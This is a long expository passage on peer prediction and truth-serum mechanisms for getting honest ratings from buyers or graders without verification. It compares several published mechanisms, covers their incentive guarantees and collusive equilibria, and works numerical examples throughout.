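A common prior is also hard to believe for a new seller. Buyers of a well-known product have read the same few hundred reviews, but these five have only their own experience. Suppose one of them has always been lucky when buying online and thinks that nine sellers in ten are good, while everyone else thinks half are. Even in a very large group, where the first assumption causes no problem, this buyer expects 0.07 for reporting "high" after a scratched lens and −0.40 for reporting "low", so she lies, as she did under peer prediction.

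Raters with the same prior can still draw different inferences from the same answer. Suppose two of the five report "low", one because the lens was scratched and the other because the courier took three weeks. The first expects other buyers to be unhappy too, while the second blames the courier and expects them to be satisfied. Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, write that they know of no scenario in which it is reasonable to assume that raters who give the same answer draw the same inferences. They have an interest in this criticism because they propose a rival method, but the courier example is plausible.

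### A version for three or more raters

Witkowski and Parkes's robust version collects the same two reports as the original, but instead of a large group it needs only three or more people, provided that there are only two possible signals. Suppose Ana is the lens buyer, and Ben and Cleo bought from the same seller. The center computes Ana's payment as follows.

1. It takes Ben's forecast y, the probability he gives to another buyer reporting "high", and sets a step δ equal to the smaller of y and 1 − y.
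2. If Ana reported "high", it raises Ben's forecast by δ. If she reported "low", it lowers it by δ.
3. It scores this shifted forecast against Cleo's report with the quadratic rule.
4. It adds a quadratic score for Ana's own forecast, also against Cleo's report.

The quadratic rule here gives scores from 0 to 1. If the forecast is q, the score is 2q − q² when Cleo reports "high" and 1 − q² when she reports "low". Submitting q when the belief is p lowers the expected score by (p − q)², so a rater again prefers the available forecast nearest to her belief.

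Ana saw "low" but doesn't know what Ben saw. Whatever he saw, the center will submit one of two forecasts on her behalf. The table compares both forecasts with what she would believe about Cleo if she also knew Ben's signal.

| Ben saw | Ben's forecast | Ana's belief given both signals | Submitted if she reports "low" | Submitted if she reports "high" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "high" | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
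| "low" | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the honest report puts the forecast 0.16 away from her belief and the lie puts it 0.41 away, so she expects to lose 0.03 points if she is honest and 0.17 if she lies. The gap is smaller in the second row (0.17 against 0.27), but honesty is still better. When the rows are weighted by how likely Ben is to have seen each signal, she expects to score about 0.13 points less by lying than by being honest. For a satisfied rater, the difference is about 0.07.

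None of the submitted forecasts is accurate, and 0.07 is far from 0.48. Ana still does best by reporting honestly, because Ben's forecast always lies between the two beliefs that she could hold after learning his signal. If Ben saw "high", his forecast is 0.71, based on that one signal. A second "high" from Ana would raise it to 0.76, and a "low" would lower it to 0.59. Her true belief is therefore above Ben's forecast if she saw "high" and below it if she saw "low". The two submitted forecasts are equally far from Ben's, one on each side, so the one on the same side as her belief is always nearer to her belief. Witkowski and Parkes prove that this ordering holds for every common prior in which quality affects the chance of a good experience and no experience is ever certain.

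Under the prior for which the original serum failed, a satisfied rater in a group of three now expects an information score of 0.79 if she is honest and 0.66 if she lies. Every total score lies between 0 and 2, so no rater owes money, and a center that multiplies the scores by a constant knows the most it can spend. In a group of four or more, the center can fix its spending exactly by leaving out one rater at random, scoring the others, and giving the rater it left out whatever remains of the budget. She must not know beforehand that she will be left out.

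The center must hold back every report until the poll closes if it uses the original serum, but with the robust version it can publish results group by group, as with the rings in peer prediction.

The new seller's five buyers would therefore be enough for the robust version, but they would still need a common prior. If Ana had expected nine sellers in ten to be good, her belief would be 0.78 after her own "low" and Ben's "high", and 0.61 after two "lows". Both are above Ben's forecasts (0.71 and 0.54), so shifting his forecast up brings it closer to her belief in either case, and she reports "high".

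### Asking before and after the experience

Ben's forecast failed as a reference point for Ana because he started from different beliefs. The center can instead use Ana's own forecast if it asks for it before the lens arrives. Witkowski and Parkes use this idea in their mechanism. The rater twice states the probability that another buyer will have a good experience, and the center infers her signal from the direction of the change.

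Her payment is the sum of two proper scores, one for each forecast, both computed against the signal that the center has inferred for another buyer. In Witkowski and Parkes's example, a customer orders a digital camera and gives the next buyer a 0.59 chance of being satisfied. The pictures disappoint her, and she lowers this to 0.34. If the other buyer turns out to be happy, the quadratic rule pays her 0.83 for the first forecast and 0.56 for the second, or about 1.40 in all. If that buyer is disappointed too, the total is 1.54. (Witkowski and Parkes give 1.54 for the happy case, which is a slip.)

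Honesty is her best reply because each forecast earns its own proper score, and the signal the center infers for her affects only someone else's payment. She needs no opinion about what the other buyer believed beforehand. The center needs a scoring rule with a lower limit, such as the quadratic rule, because it can't know in advance how large a loss it would have to cover under the logarithmic rule.

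The second forecast alone doesn't show whether the customer liked the camera. A forecast of 0.34 could come from a disappointed customer who had thought the camera was good with probability 0.7, or from a delighted one who had put that probability at 0.06. She has to give the first forecast before trying the camera, because afterwards she could invent any starting point. A conference could use the same method by asking a referee for a forecast based on the title and abstract before releasing the paper.

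Witkowski and Parkes also describe a variant in which the rater gives a forecast y beforehand and afterwards says only "high" or "low". The center moves her forecast toward her report and scores the result,

(1 − 2δ)y + 2δx,

where x is 1 for "high" and 0 for "low", against another buyer's report. With δ = 0.2, the disappointed camera buyer's 0.59 becomes 0.354, close to the 0.34 she now believes.

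The center has to choose δ without knowing how much an experience changes a rater's mind. Honesty is safe if δ is smaller than the difference between her belief after a "high" and her belief after a "low". This difference is 0.42 for the camera but only 0.18 in the running example, so δ = 0.2 moves her forecast too far there. An honest rater then expects to lose 0.011 points relative to a perfect forecast, but she would lose only 0.007 if she understated her first forecast as 0.42 and then reported "high" whatever happened. A center that uses this variant therefore needs a reliable lower limit on how informative an experience is, which the version with two forecasts doesn't require.

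### Paying more for a rare match

Forecasts are a burden on raters, especially when there are many possible answers. With two answers, a rater needs to state only one probability, which a website could present as a scale from 0 to 10, but with five stars she would have to state a whole distribution. Jurca and Faltings ask only for the answer. They return to rewarding agreement, but adjust the payment for how common the answer is. If a rater's answer matches a reference rater's, she gets 1 divided by the share of earlier raters who gave that answer. Otherwise she gets nothing.

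In the running example, suppose the published record is 65% "high" and 35% "low", as buyers expect. A match on "low" then pays 1/0.35 = 2.86 and a match on "high" pays 1/0.65 = 1.54. The lens buyer believes a peer will report "low" with probability 0.46, so she expects 1.33 for reporting "low" and 0.82 for reporting "high". A satisfied buyer expects 1.09 for "high" and 0.82 for "low". Dividing by each rating's share cancels the advantage that "high" had under the ordinary matching payment.

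The method requires that, for each answer, the raters who think a peer most likely to give it are those who would honestly give it themselves. Faltings and colleagues call such beliefs self-predicting. With two possible answers, this condition holds whenever one buyer's good experience makes another's more likely. Raters who meet the condition can still revise their beliefs in different ways, so a buyer who blames the courier and one who blames the seller may disagree about how others will answer and both still be honest.

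The published record must also be close to what raters expected before their own experience. With two answers, honesty is the best reply exactly when the published share of "high" lies between the share a dissatisfied rater expects and the share a satisfied rater expects, here 0.54 and 0.71.

This range is narrow for a seller with five reviews. Faltings and colleagues start the count for each answer at a small number such as 1, so that no published share is zero. If four of the five reviews were "high", the published share of "high" is 5/7, or 0.71. A sixth buyer who has read the reviews and takes them to be honest will put the probability that another buyer reports "high" at 0.64 if her own purchase was bad and 0.80 if it was good. The published share lies between the two, so she tells the truth. If all five reviews were "high", the published share is 6/7, or 0.86, and her two probabilities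 are 0.80 and 0.84. The published share is now higher than even a satisfied buyer's estimate. She expects 0.98 for reporting "high" and 1.11 for reporting "low", so she reports "low" even if her lens arrived in perfect condition.

Jurca and Faltings call this helpful reporting, because such a false report moves the published shares toward what raters believe. They prove that the record converges to the true distribution of opinions, though more slowly than a poll of honest people would. That may be good enough for a long-running opinion poll. It matters more to a seller with five reviews, because the false "low" moves the published share from 0.86 to 0.75, well past what buyers believe.

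Some false reports are unavoidable if the center asks only for an answer and doesn't know the prior. Jurca and Faltings prove this with two priors that lead to the same belief after different observations. Suppose one rater's prior is equivalent to having seen two "highs" and three "lows", and she then sees "high". Another rater's prior is equivalent to three "highs" and two "lows", and she sees "low". Both now have the equivalent of three of each, so they give a peer's "high" a probability of 0.5. Any given report then has the same expected payment for both raters, so no payment rule can give each a strict reason to tell the truth.

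Within this limit, the center has little choice about how to pay. Faltings and colleagues show that if a bounded payment makes helpful reporting a strict equilibrium for every prior, the reward for a match must be inversely proportional to the published share. The center can add only an amount that depends on the reference rater's report, which the rater being paid can't influence.

This form also removes the reward for guessing. A rater who knows only the published shares expects a payment of 1 whichever answer she gives, because the chance of a match and the size of the payment cancel. The center can subtract 1 so that guessing earns nothing on average. In the running example, a buyer who tries the item and reports honestly expects 1.18 before the subtraction and before she knows what she will find. To cover a dollar's worth of effort, the center has to multiply the payments by about 5.7.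 If raters may never owe money, the average payment is about $6.70, compared with almost $26 under the logarithmic rule.

Paying for matches gives raters a reason to agree on an answer in advance, a problem that Jurca and Faltings leave to future work. They suggest limiting the budget by capping the number of participants, shrinking the rewards as reports accumulate, or removing answers that almost nobody gives.

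### Using a peer's forecast to measure rarity

Radanovic and Faltings (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals*, keep the payment for rare matches but replace the published share with a forecast from the reference rater. Each rater gives an answer and a forecast, as in the truth serum. If Ana's answer matches Ben's, she gets 1 divided by the probability that Ben forecast for that answer. She also gets a proper score for her own forecast, which gives her a reason to state it honestly.

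This mechanism needs only two raters and no earlier reviews, and it works with any number of possible answers. If Ben is honest, Ana's answer can match his only if he saw the signal she reports, so the center always divides by the forecast of someone who saw that signal. When Ana reports honestly, her own belief equals that forecast, and her expected payment is exactly 1. If she reports something else, her expected payment is her belief in that answer divided by the belief of someone who saw it. The second belief is larger if beliefs are self-predicting, so she expects less than 1. The lens buyer expects 1 for reporting "low" and 0.54/0.71, or 0.75, for reporting "high".

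Radanovic and Faltings give an example with three possible answers, in which a rater who saw 0 believes that a peer saw 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. If the center simply paid her for matching the peer's report, she would report 1. Under their payment rule, her expected payment is 1 for reporting 0, 0.67 for reporting 1 and 0.6 for reporting 2.

But beliefs with more than two answers aren't always self-predicting. In the earlier example with three signals, every rater believed a peer had a 0.2 chance of seeing signal 2, whatever she had seen herself. A rater who saw signal 1 then expects 0.2/0.2 = 1 for reporting signal 2, the same as for telling the truth, so she has no reason to prefer honesty. Peer prediction handles this case, but only because the center knows the prior.

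Radanovic and Faltings prove that some restriction on beliefs is necessary with three or more answers if the center scores a rater's answer and her forecast separately. Radanovic and Faltings (2014), in *Incentives for Truthful Information Elicitation of Continuous Signals*, present a mechanism for small groups that scores the two together and needs no such restriction. It even allows signals on a continuous scale if the prior is smooth enough. But mechanisms that compare the forecasts of raters who gave the same answer still require raters to draw the same inference from the same signal. One of the later versions that Prelec lists penalizes differences between those forecasts. The buyer with the scratched lens and the buyer with the slow courier would both honestly report "low", but they would make different forecasts and be penalized.

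## Scoring raters across many similar items

The methods so far score one item at a time, so the center needs the prior, a forecast from each rater or a published record to judge how informative a match is. If the same people rate several similar items, the center can use their other reports instead. Suppose Ana and Ben both bought the lens and have each rated other purchases. They agree by chance as often as Ana's report on one item matches Ben's report on a *different* item. The center can pay Ana for agreeing with Ben on the same item more often than that.

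### Subtracting chance agreement

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) worked out this idea for questions with two answers in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*. Ana gets 1 if her report on a shared item matches Ben's. The center then takes one of Ana's other items and a different one of Ben's, and subtracts 1 if those two reports match. Instead of comparing a single pair of reports, it can subtract the rate at which the two would agree by chance. If Ana reported "high" on 80% of her other items and Ben on 60% of his, that rate is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. Ana then scores 0.44 if their reports on the lens match and −0.56 if they don't.

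In the running example, two honest raters of the same item give each pair of reports with these probabilities:

| | Ben "high" | Ben "low" |
|---|---|---|
| Ana "high" | 0.4625 | 0.1875 |
| Ana "low" | 0.1875 | 0.1625 |

If both are honest, they agree with probability 0.625 on a shared item and 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545 on different items, so each earns 0.08 on average. If both always say "high", they always agree on both, so each earns 1 − 1 = 0. Ana also earns 0 on average if only she always says "high", or if she answers by tossing a coin.

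The lens buyer tells the truth because the center subtracts more for the more common report. Each of her reports counts once towards a match on its own item and once in the subtraction for another item. After the scratched lens, reporting "high" has a 0.54 chance of a match but adds 0.65 to the expected subtraction, a net loss of 0.11. Reporting "low" has a 0.46 chance of a match and adds only 0.35, a net gain of 0.11.

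The center must multiply these payments by 12.5 to cover a dollar's worth of effort per item. If raters can never owe money, the average payment is $13.50, about half of what peer prediction cost with the logarithmic rule. The incentive shrinks when nearly all items are good. If nine in ten are good, an honest rater earns 0.029 per item, and the multiplier rises to about 35.

Dasgupta and Ghosh had crowd work and peer grading in mind, so they let raters differ in skill, as long as everyone who tries is at least as accurate as a coin toss. They prove that it is an equilibrium for all raters to make full effort and report honestly, and that no other equilibrium gives any rater a higher payoff.

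### More than two answers

With three or more possible answers, paying for exact matches can reward raters for merging different answers into one. Suppose buyers report that their parcel was "late", "damaged" or "fine", and that sellers who post parcels late also tend to pack them badly. For each pair of honest reports, the table shows the probability of that pair when both reports are about the same seller, minus its probability when they are about different sellers.

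| | Ben "late" | Ben "damaged" | Ben "fine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana "late" | +0.05 | +0.02 | −0.07 |
| Ana "damaged" | +0.02 | +0.05 | −0.07 |
| Ana "fine" | −0.07 | −0.07 | +0.14 |

Under the rule for two answers, honest raters earn the sum of the diagonal, 0.24. If both call every problem "late", the two entries of 0.02 also become matches, and the raters earn 0.28. Ana would earn only 0.21 if she did this alone, so honesty is still an equilibrium, but calling every problem "late" is another equilibrium that earns both raters more.

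This pattern is common in real grades. Exact matching is safe only if seeing one answer makes every other answer less likely for a peer. That condition fails if, for example, an essay that gets 2 out of 5 from one student becomes more likely to get a 3 from another. In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) examined 325,523 assessments that students in 17 online courses gave each other on 104 questions. The condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more.

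Their remedy, correlated agreement, counts a pair of reports as a match whenever its entry in the table is positive. "Late" and "damaged" now match each other, and honest raters score 0.28 without merging the two answers. No strategy can score higher, because honest reporting already counts every positive entry and no negative ones. A rater who always gives the same answer scores 0, because each row and column of the table sums to zero.

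But a buyer whose parcel was damaged can now say "late" at no cost. Correlated agreement can't separate two answers whose rows have the same signs, and about half of the course questions had such answers. More elaborate scores of the same kind don't always help. For any table with the pattern above, Shnayder and colleagues prove that no payment for pairs of reports, minus the same payment for pairs on different items, makes honesty strictly better than every other joint strategy, even if the center knows the exact numbers. (They set aside the case in which both raters relabel the answers in the same way.)

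The center needs only the signs in the table, which it can learn from the reports. It splits the items into two halves and uses the reports on each half to decide what counts as a match in the other. Raters can't gain by distorting what the center learns, because honest reports scored with the true signs already earn the maximum. With few items, the center will get some signs wrong, so the guarantee is approximate. In the paper's bound, the number of items needed grows with the cube of the number of possible answers and quadruples when the permitted error is halved.

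### Paying for information

Two buyers who report "late" and "damaged" as the same rating give the center less information. In *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) propose paying raters for that information. Each rater receives the mutual information between her reports and a peer's, which measures how much knowing one set of reports helps predict the other.

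Shannon's version of this measure, mutual information, is the average of ln r over shared items, where r is the probability of a pair of reports on the same item divided by the pair's probability on different items. In the running example, r is 1.09 for two "highs", 1.33 for two "lows" and 0.82 for a mismatch, which gives mutual information of 0.015. If Ana changes a fifth of her "lows" to "high", it falls to 0.011. If she always says "high", it is 0.

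Ana can't raise it by garbling her signals, because nothing she does to them without looking at the items again can make her reports more informative about Ben's than the signals were. This also explains why peer prediction works. Under the logarithmic rule, an honest rater in the running example has an expected score of −0.632, while a forecast of 0.65, made without trying the item, has an expected score of −0.647. The difference is the same 0.015. Kong and Schoenebeck fit peer prediction, the Bayesian truth serum and the rule of Dasgupta and Ghosh into this framework.

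However, the center has to estimate the mutual information from reports, and Kong and Schoenebeck assume that it has infinitely many reports. Kong (2021), in *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks*, explains that no finite number of items gives an unbiased estimate of Shannon mutual information. A measure that is a polynomial of degree d in the probabilities can be estimated without bias from only d items.

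### The determinant mechanism

Such a measure was already available in Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*. It uses the determinant of the joint table of two raters' reports. For two honest raters in the running example, this is

0.4625 × 0.1625 − 0.1875 × 0.1875 = 0.04.

If Ana always says "high", her "low" row is all zeros, so the determinant is zero. If she changes a fifth of her "low" ratings to "high", the "high" row becomes 0.50 and 0.22, and the "low" row becomes 0.15 and 0.13. The determinant drops to 0.50 × 0.13 − 0.22 × 0.15 = 0.032.

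This happens because the determinant of a product of tables is the product of their determinants. Ana's strategy is a table giving the probability of each report after each signal, and garbling multiplies the joint table by it. Her strategy has determinant 0.8, so the joint table's determinant falls from 0.04 to 0.04 × 0.8 = 0.032. Every strategy's determinant is between −1 and 1, and only honesty and relabelling reach those limits. So lying can't move the joint table's determinant further from zero, whatever Ben does with his own signals.

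The payment is an estimate of the determinant's square, which Kong obtains from two separate batches of items. The center counts each pair of reports within a batch, takes the determinant of each table of counts, and multiplies the two. With two items in a batch, the determinant is:

- 1 if both raters said "high" about one item and "low" about the other;
- −1 if they disagreed on both items, each giving one "high" and one "low";
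- 0 otherwise.

For honest raters, the first case has probability 0.150 and the second 0.070, so the average is 0.08. For two raters who toss coins, both cases have probability 0.125, so the average is 0. If the center squared the determinant from one batch, honest raters would average 0.22 and coin-tossers 0.25, because squaring removes the minus sign. Multiplying the determinants from two independent batches gives honest raters an average of 0.08² = 0.0064 and coin-tossers an average of 0.

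Each batch needs at least as many items as there are possible answers, because otherwise the table of counts has determinant zero. With two batches, a question with two possible answers therefore requires at least four items in total, and a five-star scale requires at least ten.

Four items are enough for the proof, but in practice the center would want many more, because the payments with four are so extreme. If carefully trying each item takes effort worth $1, the multiplier must be $625. An honest rater then gets nothing about 95% of the time, wins $625 with probability 0.028 and owes $625 with probability 0.021.

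The determinant does separate "late" from "damaged". If honest buyers say "late" 30% of the time, "damaged" 30% and "fine" 40%, the determinant of their joint table is 0.0021, and it falls to 0 if either buyer gives the same report for both problems. But in the earlier example with three signals, the determinant is 0 even if everyone is honest, because a rater with signal 2 has beliefs halfway between those of raters with the other two signals. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) gives the required condition, strict correlation, as each rater having at least one peer with whom the determinant isn't 0 when both are honest. This condition is more demanding than stochastic relevance.

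The payments also measure how good the raters are. Kong shows that the difference between two raters' expected payments is proportional to the difference in how informative they are about an item's true quality, if at least three raters are informative and their errors are independent once that quality is known. With enough items, a center could use this to find its most careful graders without checking any grades itself.

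### What each guarantee rules out

Work on multi-task mechanisms, which score raters on several similar items together, uses three guarantees besides honesty being an equilibrium.

| Guarantee | What it rules out | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Informed truthfulness | Any joint strategy that pays more than honesty, and any that pays as much while a rater ignores her signals | Blurring or swapping some answers at no cost |
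| Strong truthfulness | All of the above, and every tie with honesty except everyone relabelling the answers in the same way | Honesty not being a rater's best reply when others lie |
| Dominant truthfulness | Any gain from lying, whatever the other raters do | A joint strategy that pays everyone more than honesty |

Correlated agreement is informed truthful. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule is also strongly truthful when there are two answers and raters' experiences are positively related. In the last row, honesty can be best for each rater separately even if some joint lie would pay them all more, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Kong therefore proves both informed and dominant truthfulness for the determinant mechanism.

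Shnayder and colleagues argue that informed truthfulness is enough in practice, because a rater who has made the effort and can't gain by lying will probably tell the truth. That seems reasonable for a student grading essays, but less so for a buyer who would rather report a damaged parcel as late to be kind to the seller, since correlated agreement doesn't lower her score for doing so.

### What the center must already know

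The determinant mechanism pays Ana the same whether she rates honestly or consistently calls good experiences "low" and bad ones "high". *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (Zheng, Yu and Chen, 2021) shows that no payment rule can prevent this unless the center knows enough about how the raters' signals are related.

Suppose the center sees Ben's honest reports and knows which items Ana grouped together, but not what she called each group. Ben rated 71% of the items in one group "high" and 54% in the other. If the center knows that Ana's and Ben's tastes agree, it can tell that the first group is Ana's "high". If Ana's taste might instead be the opposite of Ben's, either group could be her "high", and no payment can make honest labels strictly better for her than swapped ones in both cases. Dasgupta and Ghosh can penalise relabelling because they rule out opposite tastes. The determinant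 mechanism allows opposite tastes, so it can't penalise relabelling.

Zheng and colleagues also give an exact condition for payment rules that score each of a rater's reports separately. All the rules here do this except the determinant mechanism. The center must be able to divide a rater's possible beliefs about her peers into regions, one for each answer, whose borders form a pattern called a power diagram. The borders may depend on how often the peers give each answer, but only linearly.

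With two possible answers, the border is a single cut-off. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, a rater does best to report "high" if she thinks a peer's chance of reporting "high" is above the overall share of "high" reports. In the running example, this share is 0.65. Her estimate is below 0.65 after a bad experience and above it after a good one, so she does best to tell the truth.

Scoring raters across many similar items avoids a problem that Jurca and Faltings found with a single item, where a rater who saw a "high" and another who saw a "low" can both hold a belief of 0.5. If the first is rating a set of items with 40% "highs" and the second a set with 60%, the center can see those shares and set the cut-off at 0.4 for the first rater and 0.6 for the second.

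### Learning the payment from the reports

*Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* again uses mutual information, but the center learns the payment formula from the reports. With Shannon's measure, Ana gets 1 + ln r, calculated from her and Ben's reports on a shared item, minus r calculated from their reports on different items. When r is correct and both raters are honest, the subtracted term averages 1, so her average payment equals the mutual information.

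The center doesn't know r and has to estimate it, but an error in the estimate can only lower the expected payment. In the running example, if the center overestimated how closely experiences are related and used ratios of 1.2, 2 and 0.5, honest raters would receive −0.04 on average instead of 0.015. Raters therefore can't raise their own pay by misleading the center while it is learning r.

With a finite number of items, the method makes honesty better than other joint strategies, up to a small error, whenever the signals are stochastically relevant. In the example with three signals, a rater who saw signal 2 expects to lose 0.026 by reporting signal 1, whereas under correlated agreement her average payment is zero whichever signal she reports. The signals can also be continuous, such as drivers' commuting times. The center can score a rater against a machine-learning program's prediction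 based on everyone else's reports, which helps when many raters are careless.

### When items or raters differ

All these methods assume that the items look alike to raters beforehand. Suppose half of the sellers have a badge, and nine in ten badged sellers are good but only one in ten of the others. Half of all sellers are still good, so the overall share of "highs" remains 0.65. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, a buyer who gets a scratched lens from a badged seller sees a 0.73 chance of a "high" from the next buyer. That is above the cut-off of 0.65, so she reports "high". A satisfied buyer from a seller without a badge puts that chance at 0.52 and reports "low". The reports therefore depend only on who has a badge, which the center already knew.

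The remedy is to compare badged sellers only with each other. Their share of "highs" is 0.81, and the buyer with the scratched lens is below that, so she tells the truth. A seller with several hundred good ratings likewise belongs with sellers who have similar records. (Raters can also agree on some visible feature of the items and ignore quality altogether, a problem that sorting doesn't solve.)

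The methods also assume that a rater uses the same strategy for every item. If Ana and Ben see four items in the same order, they can both report "high", "low", "high", "low". If the center uses the first two items as one batch and the last two as the other, each batch has determinant 1 and they earn 1 every time, compared with an average of 0.0064 for honesty. Shuffling the items separately for each rater prevents this. Shnayder and colleagues prove that, after shuffling, varying one's strategy from item to item doesn't change expected pay under rules like theirs. Their proof doesn't cover the determinant mechanism, so Kong has to assume a consistent strategy. Shuffling also does little in a marketplace where every seller has a name, because raters can coordinate by name instead of by order.

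Differences between raters matter less here than in peer prediction. Correlated agreement works as long as the signs in the table are the same for every pair of raters, even if the numbers vary. The determinant mechanism works even when it pairs a fan of action films with a fan of romantic comedies who dislikes whatever the first one likes. Both batches then tend to have negative determinants, whose product is positive. The same two people would lose money by being honest under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule.

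### Noisy scores and raters who dislike risk

These guarantees concern average payments. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, point out that people often care about something else, such as a letter grade or a bonus for scoring above a threshold. Kong gives a good reason to pay such bonuses, showing that with unlimited items, the cheapest way to motivate effort is to pay a fixed sum if the reports are informative enough and nothing otherwise.

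Ana and Ben each rate the same two items. For each item, the center gives Ana 1 point if her report matches Ben's, subtracts 1 if it matches his report on the other item, and averages the results for the two items. In the running example, an honest Ana scores 1 with probability 0.15, −1 with probability 0.07 and 0 otherwise. If she always says "high", she always scores 0. Honesty gives her a higher average score, but if she weighs losses more than about 2.1 times as heavily as equal gains, she does better by always saying "high".

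Paying more for a rare match has the opposite weakness. The largest payment is for a match on "low". An honest rater gets this match with probability 0.16, while a rater who always says "low" gets it with probability 0.35, so a rater who only wants the top score will always say "low".

Zhang and colleagues therefore ask for a stronger property, stochastic dominance. For any target score, honesty must give a rater at least as good a chance of reaching it as any other strategy. Any rater who prefers higher scores then prefers honesty, whatever her attitude to risk. They find that none of the existing mechanisms they examine has this property without strong assumptions about the signals.

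The lottery tickets that Miller and colleagues suggested for risk-averse raters provide it. If the center uses the two-item score to set the chance of winning a fixed prize, an honest rater wins with probability 0.54, and a rater who always says "high" wins with probability 0.50. The lottery also adds noise. Zhang and colleagues measure a score's sensitivity, defined as how much its average rises with effort, divided by its standard deviation. For a score that averages matches over 100 items, a single lottery cuts sensitivity to a tenth of its previous value. Dividing the items into groups and holding a separate lottery for each group restores part of the lost sensitivity.

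Their own mechanism, enforced agreement, needs no lottery when there are only two answers. The center decides in advance how many "highs" each rater may give, say 65 out of 100. If Ana gives 80, the center changes 15 of them to "low" at random, then pays her for each match with Ben. If she saw 65 "highs" and reports honestly, she expects 62.5 matches. If she says "high" every time, the center flips 35 reports at random and she expects 54.5. Any lie replaces likely matches with less likely ones and so lowers her chance of reaching any given score.

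In simulations, Zhang and colleagues found that enforced agreement was the most sensitive of the stochastically dominant mechanisms for two answers, except when the two answers were almost equally common. The version that requires half "highs" and half "lows" needs no knowledge of the prior, and it still beat the lottery version of the payment for rare matches in most cases. They also simulated 50 raters sharing 500 items, with a bonus for scores in the top quarter, and enforced agreement needed the least money to produce a given level of effort. The simulated reports were based on probabilities estimated from real labelling data, but the simulations did not test how real people respond to the payments. With more than two answers, enforced agreement loses its guarantee, because some ways of relabelling the answers give a better chance of certain scores. The most sensitive option that keeps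 the guarantee is then the payment for rare matches, with a separate lottery for each item.

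## Reports that carry no information, and collusion

Peer prediction also has equilibria in which raters ignore what they saw, and in the running example these can pay more than honest reporting.

### The other equilibria of peer prediction

Suppose every buyer in the running example reports "high" regardless of her signal. Under the logarithmic rule, each buyer scores −0.34, while a buyer who alone reported "low" would score −0.62. Always reporting "high" is therefore an uninformative equilibrium, in which every rater's best reply ignores her signal. Buyers score higher in it than they do by reporting honestly, which averages −0.63. Always reporting "low" is also an equilibrium, but buyers score only −0.77, which is worse than honest reporting. A buyer who alone reported "high" would score −1.24.

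If raters are paid $42 a point plus $27.55, an honest rater earns about $1 on average. If everyone reports "high" instead, each earns about $13 without having to open the parcel.

Raters can also settle on a mix of honest and dishonest reports. If one in five dissatisfied buyers reports "high" and everyone else is honest, a dissatisfied buyer estimates a 0.63 chance that a peer reports "high". At that probability, both reports give her the same expected payoff.

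| What buyers do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Everyone reports "high" | −0.34 |
| One in five dissatisfied buyers reports "high", the rest are honest | −0.59 |
| Everyone is honest | −0.63 |
| Everyone reports "low" | −0.77 |

The second row is also a tipping point. A dissatisfied buyer who expects more than about a fifth of the others like her to report "high" does better by reporting "high" too, and if they all expect this, they end up in the first row. That threshold is low, given that about 15% of eBay's unhappiest buyers gave the seller an open positive rating without being paid to agree with each other.

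Miller and colleagues expected raters to choose honesty anyway, because they have few chances to communicate and most people prefer not to lie. Gao, Mao and colleagues, in *Trick or Treat*, find little theory or evidence to support this. (Their own experiment comes later, with the other tests on people.)

### Why the center can't remove them

Jurca and Faltings (2014), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, show that with two possible signals and one reference report, any payments that make honest reporting an equilibrium also make it an equilibrium for everyone to report "high" and for everyone to report "low". For honesty to be an equilibrium, a satisfied rater must prefer to report "high" and a dissatisfied one "low", although they differ only in how likely they think the peer is to report "high". So "high" must pay more when the peer is certain to report "high", and "low" must pay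 more when the peer is certain to report "low".

It also means that two raters who disagree earn less between them than A + D. In the running example, the average payment for honesty is therefore less than 0.65A + 0.35D, which can't exceed the larger of A and D, so at least one kind of unanimity always pays more than honesty.

Changing the payments only changes which uninformative report pays the most. In Jurca and Faltings's example, customers rate a plumber they believe has a 0.8 probability of being good. The center pays a customer $2.62 for matching another customer's bad report and $1.54 for matching a good one. Honest customers earn about $1.40 on average, but they would each earn the maximum of $2.62 if they all called him bad.

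Comparing each report with several others gives the center more options, but some uninformative equilibrium always remains. If the other raters choose their reports without regard to what they saw, a rater's own signal doesn't help her predict those reports, so she has no reason to use it either. The raters are then playing an ordinary game with a fixed table of payments, and every such game with a finite number of options has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random. Gao and colleagues cite Jurca and Faltings, as well as Waggoner and Chen's *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, for the general conclusion that a center can't avoid these equilibria when it compares reports only with each other.

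### Making unanimity pay badly

The center can still make the uninformative equilibria unattractive. Jurca and Faltings do this by paying a rater most when all but one of the others agree with her. Honest raters will often produce one dissenting report because real products have occasional defects, but raters who have agreed to give the same answer never will.

This takes at least four raters. "Low" has to be the better report for some number of "highs" among the others, and "high" for some larger number. Neither number can be zero or everyone, because that would reward unanimity, so each rater needs at least three others. These payments work in the running example:

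| "Highs" among the other three | Payment for "low" | Payment for "high" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.10 | $0 |
| 1 | $4 | $0 |
| 2 | $0 | $3 |
| 3 | $0 | $0.10 |

If the other buyers report honestly, the lens buyer expects $1.35 for reporting "low" and $1.02 for "high". A satisfied buyer expects $1.03 for "high" and $0.72 for "low". Honest reporting therefore pays $1.14 on average, compared with $0.10 when everyone gives the same report. Unanimous reporting is still an equilibrium, but buyers have no reason to prefer it.

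The center can instead pay the ten cents to a lone dissenter. Unanimity then stops being an equilibrium, because any one rater gains by breaking it. But a different arrangement becomes stable, in which three raters always report "low" and the fourth always reports "high". The three get $4 each, the fourth gets ten cents, and none can gain by switching. Gao and colleagues point out that raters who can't communicate will find it hard to divide up the roles. But a group that rates together every week could take turns as the dissenter, and would average about $3 each.

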